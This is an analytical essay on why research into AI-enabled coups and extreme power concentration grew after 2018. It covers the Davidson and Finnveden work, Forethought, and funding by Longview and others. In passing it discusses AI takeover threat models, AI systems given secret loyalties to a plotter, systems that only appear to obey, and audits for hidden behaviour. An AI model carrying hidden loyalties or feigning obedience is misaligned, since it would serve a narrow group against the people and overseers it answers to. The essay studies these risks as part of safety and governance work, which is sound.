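- People who thought about superhuman AI expected alignment to be very hard, so they considered AI takeover the likelier danger.
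- They also expected AI takeover to be worse. Misaligned systems might kill everyone or leave a future with nothing of value in it. Even a selfish human ruler would eventually have more resources than he could use, and might do something good with the rest.
- Talk of power grabs can become polarised, with everyone accusing particular individuals. It is easier to unite people behind keeping humanity in control.

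Davidson was guessing about the reasoning of a whole community rather than that of GovAI in particular. Speaking for himself, he said he thought AI would most likely be easy to align, with small problems along the way, and that this optimism had made him relatively more interested in human power grabs.

Optimism about alignment can greatly change how someone ranks AI-enabled coups against AI takeover. Suppose AI takeover has probability *m*, and an AI-enabled coup has probability *c* if takeover does not happen. The overall chance of a coup is then (1 − *m*)*c*. Davidson's estimates of about 10% for each danger imply that *c* is about 11%. Somebody who accepts that 11% but puts AI takeover at 80% gets only 2.2% for a coup, making takeover 36 times as likely. This calculation exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a plotter could succeed for a while with AI systems that only appear to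 obey him. Still, two people who agree completely about politics could disagree about whether coups deserve any attention because they disagree about alignment.

Davidson's earlier work probably mattered too. He had studied how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research, which leads fairly directly to the question of who would be in charge of a company whose researchers were all machines. Lukas Finnveden had co-written *AGI and Lock-In*, about how an institution run by AI could last. Between them, they had studied how a small group might get far ahead and how it might stay there. I infer this connection from their publications, as neither man has described his path in quite this way.

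Davidson also told Wiblin that Finnveden had worked on the subject the longest, but full-time for less than a year, and that he himself had spent even less time on it. Full-time work therefore started in 2024 at the earliest. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In* with Finnveden, had been talking about the issue for a few years by then.

### Faster progress in AI

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI research could easily begin to accelerate itself within a couple of years, and that somebody could create secret loyalties during that acceleration. He cited the results of o3, an OpenAI model announced in December 2024, as a sign of very fast progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer. He expected many parts of AI research to consist of such tasks.

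He made a similar argument on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in an interview that *Cognitive Revolution* rebroadcast as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He said that five years earlier language models could write only a few paragraphs before going off topic, and that they were now solving difficult maths problems. If they matched the best AI researchers within a few years, the workforce could grow from perhaps 1,000 people to millions of automated researchers. He described a "phase shift" when AI replaces people completely, because a leader still needs officials and soldiers as long as AI only helps them do their jobs.

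Faster progress in AI made the danger of totalitarianism easier to take seriously, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it gave people a reason to work on every danger from AI, not this one in particular. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, and many researchers responded by working on frontier regulation.

### The OpenAI board crisis and American politics

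In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, lost her seat. She had been on GovAI's wider team in 2018.

The crisis's influence on this research is plausible but undocumented. The timing fits well, since Finnveden began full-time work at most about 14 months before the early 2025 interview, and probably some months after the crisis. The crisis also gave anyone who had relied on a board to restrain the head of an AI company reason to reconsider, although it showed how much power the staff had. Wiblin and Davidson discussed how AI researchers would lose that power by automating their own jobs, and Davidson suggested that researchers might refuse to let companies record their screens as training data. However, he did not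 cite the crisis when he explained his interest in power grabs.

US politics is less likely to have been the original trigger. Davidson told AXRP that democracies no longer looked nearly as robust to executive coups, that many commentators saw serious backsliding in the United States, and that Donald Trump had clashed with the military when he wanted its help against protests. On Cognitive Revolution, he gave the example of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Its attempts to fire civil servants met resistance partly because the state still needed people to do the work, an obstacle that AI could remove.

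DOGE began work in January 2025, when most of the research for the coups report was probably finished. Alarm about American democracy doesn't seem to have been enough to prompt research either. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 was followed by Garfinkel's essay on democracy and little else. Fear of Trump's return may have motivated someone in 2024, but the events of 2025 better explain why the report found a receptive audience than why it was written.

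### Forethought's relaunch

Forethought started in its present form in mid-2024 and announced itself in March 2025, a month before it published the coups report. It took over some of the legal and administrative structure of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, whose fellowships and other programmes had ended. Davidson founded the new group with the philosopher William MacAskill, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar.

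According to Forethought's fundraising page, *Donate*, most work to date had gone into reducing misalignment, partly because early researchers had made the foundational case for it. This is plausible for a small field, since Bostrom had written a whole book about misalignment that newcomers could criticise and extend, while Dafoe had given forms of government two pages. Forethought has an interest in describing its own subjects as neglected, but the publication counts for the earlier years support the claim.

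The relaunch came too late to explain why the research began, since Davidson and Finnveden had already done most of their work at Open Philanthropy. But it gave researchers a permanent place to work on the subject. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he found the group's collaborative atmosphere more enjoyable and productive than his previous research environment. Forethought also employed Stefan Torges to get its findings put into practice. He worked mainly on AI-enabled coups, including policy proposals and plans for auditing models for secret loyalties. Nobody at GovAI had been responsible for following up on totalitarianism in this way.

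### Where the money came from

Some funding came before the report. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million, with reviews of proposals starting in July and October. It funded 13 projects. The institute explains in *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* that its initial goal was partly to find out who was working on the problem.

The institute's call covered both economic and political power, and most of the projects it describes are not about coups. One grant paid the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to investigate the influence of AI developers, and another funded work to protect open models against people who remove their safeguards. At least three projects came closer to Dafoe's question: an index of how AI contributes to autocracy, a model of how power might become permanently locked in, and a review of mass surveillance and emergency powers.

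Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants, started a more focused programme in 2026. In its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, it expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year, for 6 to 18 months. It also offered academics, officers and engineers career funding, typically for about three months, to help them move into the field. Applications closed on 2 July 2026.

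| Funder | Date | Public amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | Up to $4 million in total | AI and concentrated power, broadly defined |
| Open Philanthropy | October 2024 | $15,961,273 | General support for Longview |
| Private donors and institutions | About 2025 | $5.2 million over 12 months | All of Forethought's work |
| Longview | 2026 | Typically $100,000 to $2 million a year per grant | Extreme power concentration |

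Open Philanthropy's role is the hardest to measure. It listed its grant to Longview under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, and did not reserve the money for work on concentrated power. Open Philanthropy probably contributed more to the coups report through the time Davidson and Finnveden spent on it while they worked there.

Open Philanthropy later renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, a page on the crowdfunding site Manifund, both Coefficient Giving and Longview had evaluated Forethought and recommended it to donors. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher who gave Forethought some of the money he had to distribute through the site, commented that Open Philanthropy could not fund it directly, for reasons he did not consider important. Coefficient Giving's *Request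 for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, and the foundation expected its total giving in that area to grow during the year.

Most of the large sums dedicated to the subject therefore came after the first research. The report gave Longview's applicants problems to work on, and by February 2026 Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* was offering newcomers funding and advice even if they had no concrete project. In 2018 a new researcher would have had to find both the research questions and the funding.

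### Why short timelines helped

Dafoe wrote in 2018 that questions about domestic politics would generally matter less if human-level AI arrived within ten years. By 2025 Davidson thought AI could automate AI research within a few years, yet he was working on domestic politics full-time. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider how long each route to power would take. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours rough estimates.

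| Route | How soon or how quickly? |
|---|---|
| Somebody creates secret loyalties inside an AI company | The risk could arise within a couple of years |
| A small group builds its own army | Conceivable within a few years, if AI is very good at designing weapons |
| A plotter uses the state's automated forces | Probably years away, with visible warning |
| An elected leader removes the checks on his power | Perhaps ten years to absolute power, but perhaps only four until he is very hard to stop |

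Dafoe's remark makes good sense for the last route. An American leader who wanted to rewrite the Constitution legally would need large majorities in both houses of Congress and among the states, and senators serve for six years. Inequality and public opinion also tend to change slowly. If AI transforms the world before these processes have had their effect, research on them has less to contribute.

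The danger from secret loyalties begins as soon as AI systems do a company's research. Shorter timelines bring that moment closer and leave less time to prepare safeguards.

Short timelines also lead researchers to focus on the decisions of a few AI companies. In 2018 this was a reason to study races between laboratories and set domestic politics aside. Researchers studying coups later examined whether one of the few people making those decisions might seize power.

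The available remedies can also be put in place quickly. A company can restrict what its staff may do with internal models, publish the rules those models follow, and require several people to approve large uses of computing power, without waiting for a constitutional amendment. Longview asked for projects that produce useful results in months rather than years. Dafoe's advice was therefore reasonable for slow changes in government, but it should not have applied to the whole subject.

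### From slow change to sudden seizure

The research questions did change. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that most of his research was about seizing power, the first stage, and that consolidating control came afterwards. Wiblin had asked about the Chinese Communist Party, which took power in the 1940s and might use AI to keep it indefinitely. Davidson replied that the party still depended on soldiers, who might refuse truly terrible orders, and on the people who run the economy, and that obedient AI could end this dependence. His answer is close to Dafoe's original warning about existing rulers.

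Slow change remained part of the subject. In Hadshar's main scenario, AI executives gain control gradually, without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a similar drift, which voters accept because they are getting richer.

Hadshar also stressed how little researchers agreed. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, she wrote that some people worried mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. One of the things she most wanted to understand was whether deliberate power grabs matter more than a gradual loss of influence by ordinary people.

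By 2026 funders were paying for work on both the older questions and the newer ones. Four of Longview Philanthropy's twelve priority areas closely match items in section 4.1 of the 2018 agenda: surveillance, autonomous weapons, the distribution of economic power, and AI tools for citizens. Others, such as secret loyalties and law-following AI, come from the newer research. Longview also described a possible global regime that would outlast its leaders and have no foreign power to overthrow it, an idea Caplan would have recognized. The possibility of a quick seizure of power gave people a reason to start work soon, and some of them then returned to the older questions.

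### The growth as a test of the four explanations

If the priority on misalignment held the research back, the research should have grown because people became less worried about misalignment, or at least more willing to work on something else. Davidson's account fits this very well. The field as a whole changed much less. About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. A few dozen work on concentrated power. 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration second among the world's problems, but it told Forethought that the group's research was one of the main influences on that ranking. The higher ranking therefore resulted largely from the early growth, though it may have brought in more people since.

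If difficulty had held the research back, better evidence or methods should have come before it grew. This did happen for secret loyalties, because Anthropic published its experiment on models with hidden behaviour in January 2024, around the earliest date Finnveden could have started full-time. But the theory of military coups had been available since 2014, and Davidson and Finnveden mostly had to break the problem down themselves. By early 2025 they had together spent less than two researcher-years of full-time work on it, while GovAI had 21 researcher-years from 2018 to 2020. This comparison slightly understates the effort behind the later work, because it leaves out Hadshar's work and everything Davidson and Finnveden had already learned from related projects.

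The hardest uncertainties remained when the researchers published. Serhat, a commenter on Forethought's Manifund page, accepted that the threats in the coups report were plausible but reasonably asked what evidence established their relative likelihood and how anyone could test whether the safeguards work. The researchers went ahead without answers to these questions, as GovAI had with the Windfall Clause.

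Political awkwardness seems to have got worse, though it should have eased before the research grew if it had been holding the research back. Davidson told AXRP that the word "coup" can sound extreme and accusatory, and that in many settings he preferred to talk about "system integrity" or checks and balances. He also advised 80,000 Hours listeners against discussing the danger in a polarising way or singling out individuals. Longview excluded partisan proposals and warned applicants that others might politicise their work. The researchers managed the problem by writing about offices, such as head of state or chief executive, without naming people.

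Ties to AI companies did not stop the researchers either. Forethought named company leaders as possible plotters and was still advising staff at those companies afterwards. Nanda, who worked for one of the companies, gave Forethought money. A similar report might have been received less well in 2018, but by 2025 researchers could evidently make the accusation and keep their contacts.

Departures from GovAI do not seem to explain the gap. If they did, we would expect the research to have grown because former GovAI researchers returned to the subject or a new team replaced them. Most of the former researchers did not return, and the work began inside Open Philanthropy before a new team formed at Forethought. The people who began it had never been part of GovAI's core team, but they had time to concentrate on the question. GovAI could have given one of its remaining researchers that time in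 2019.
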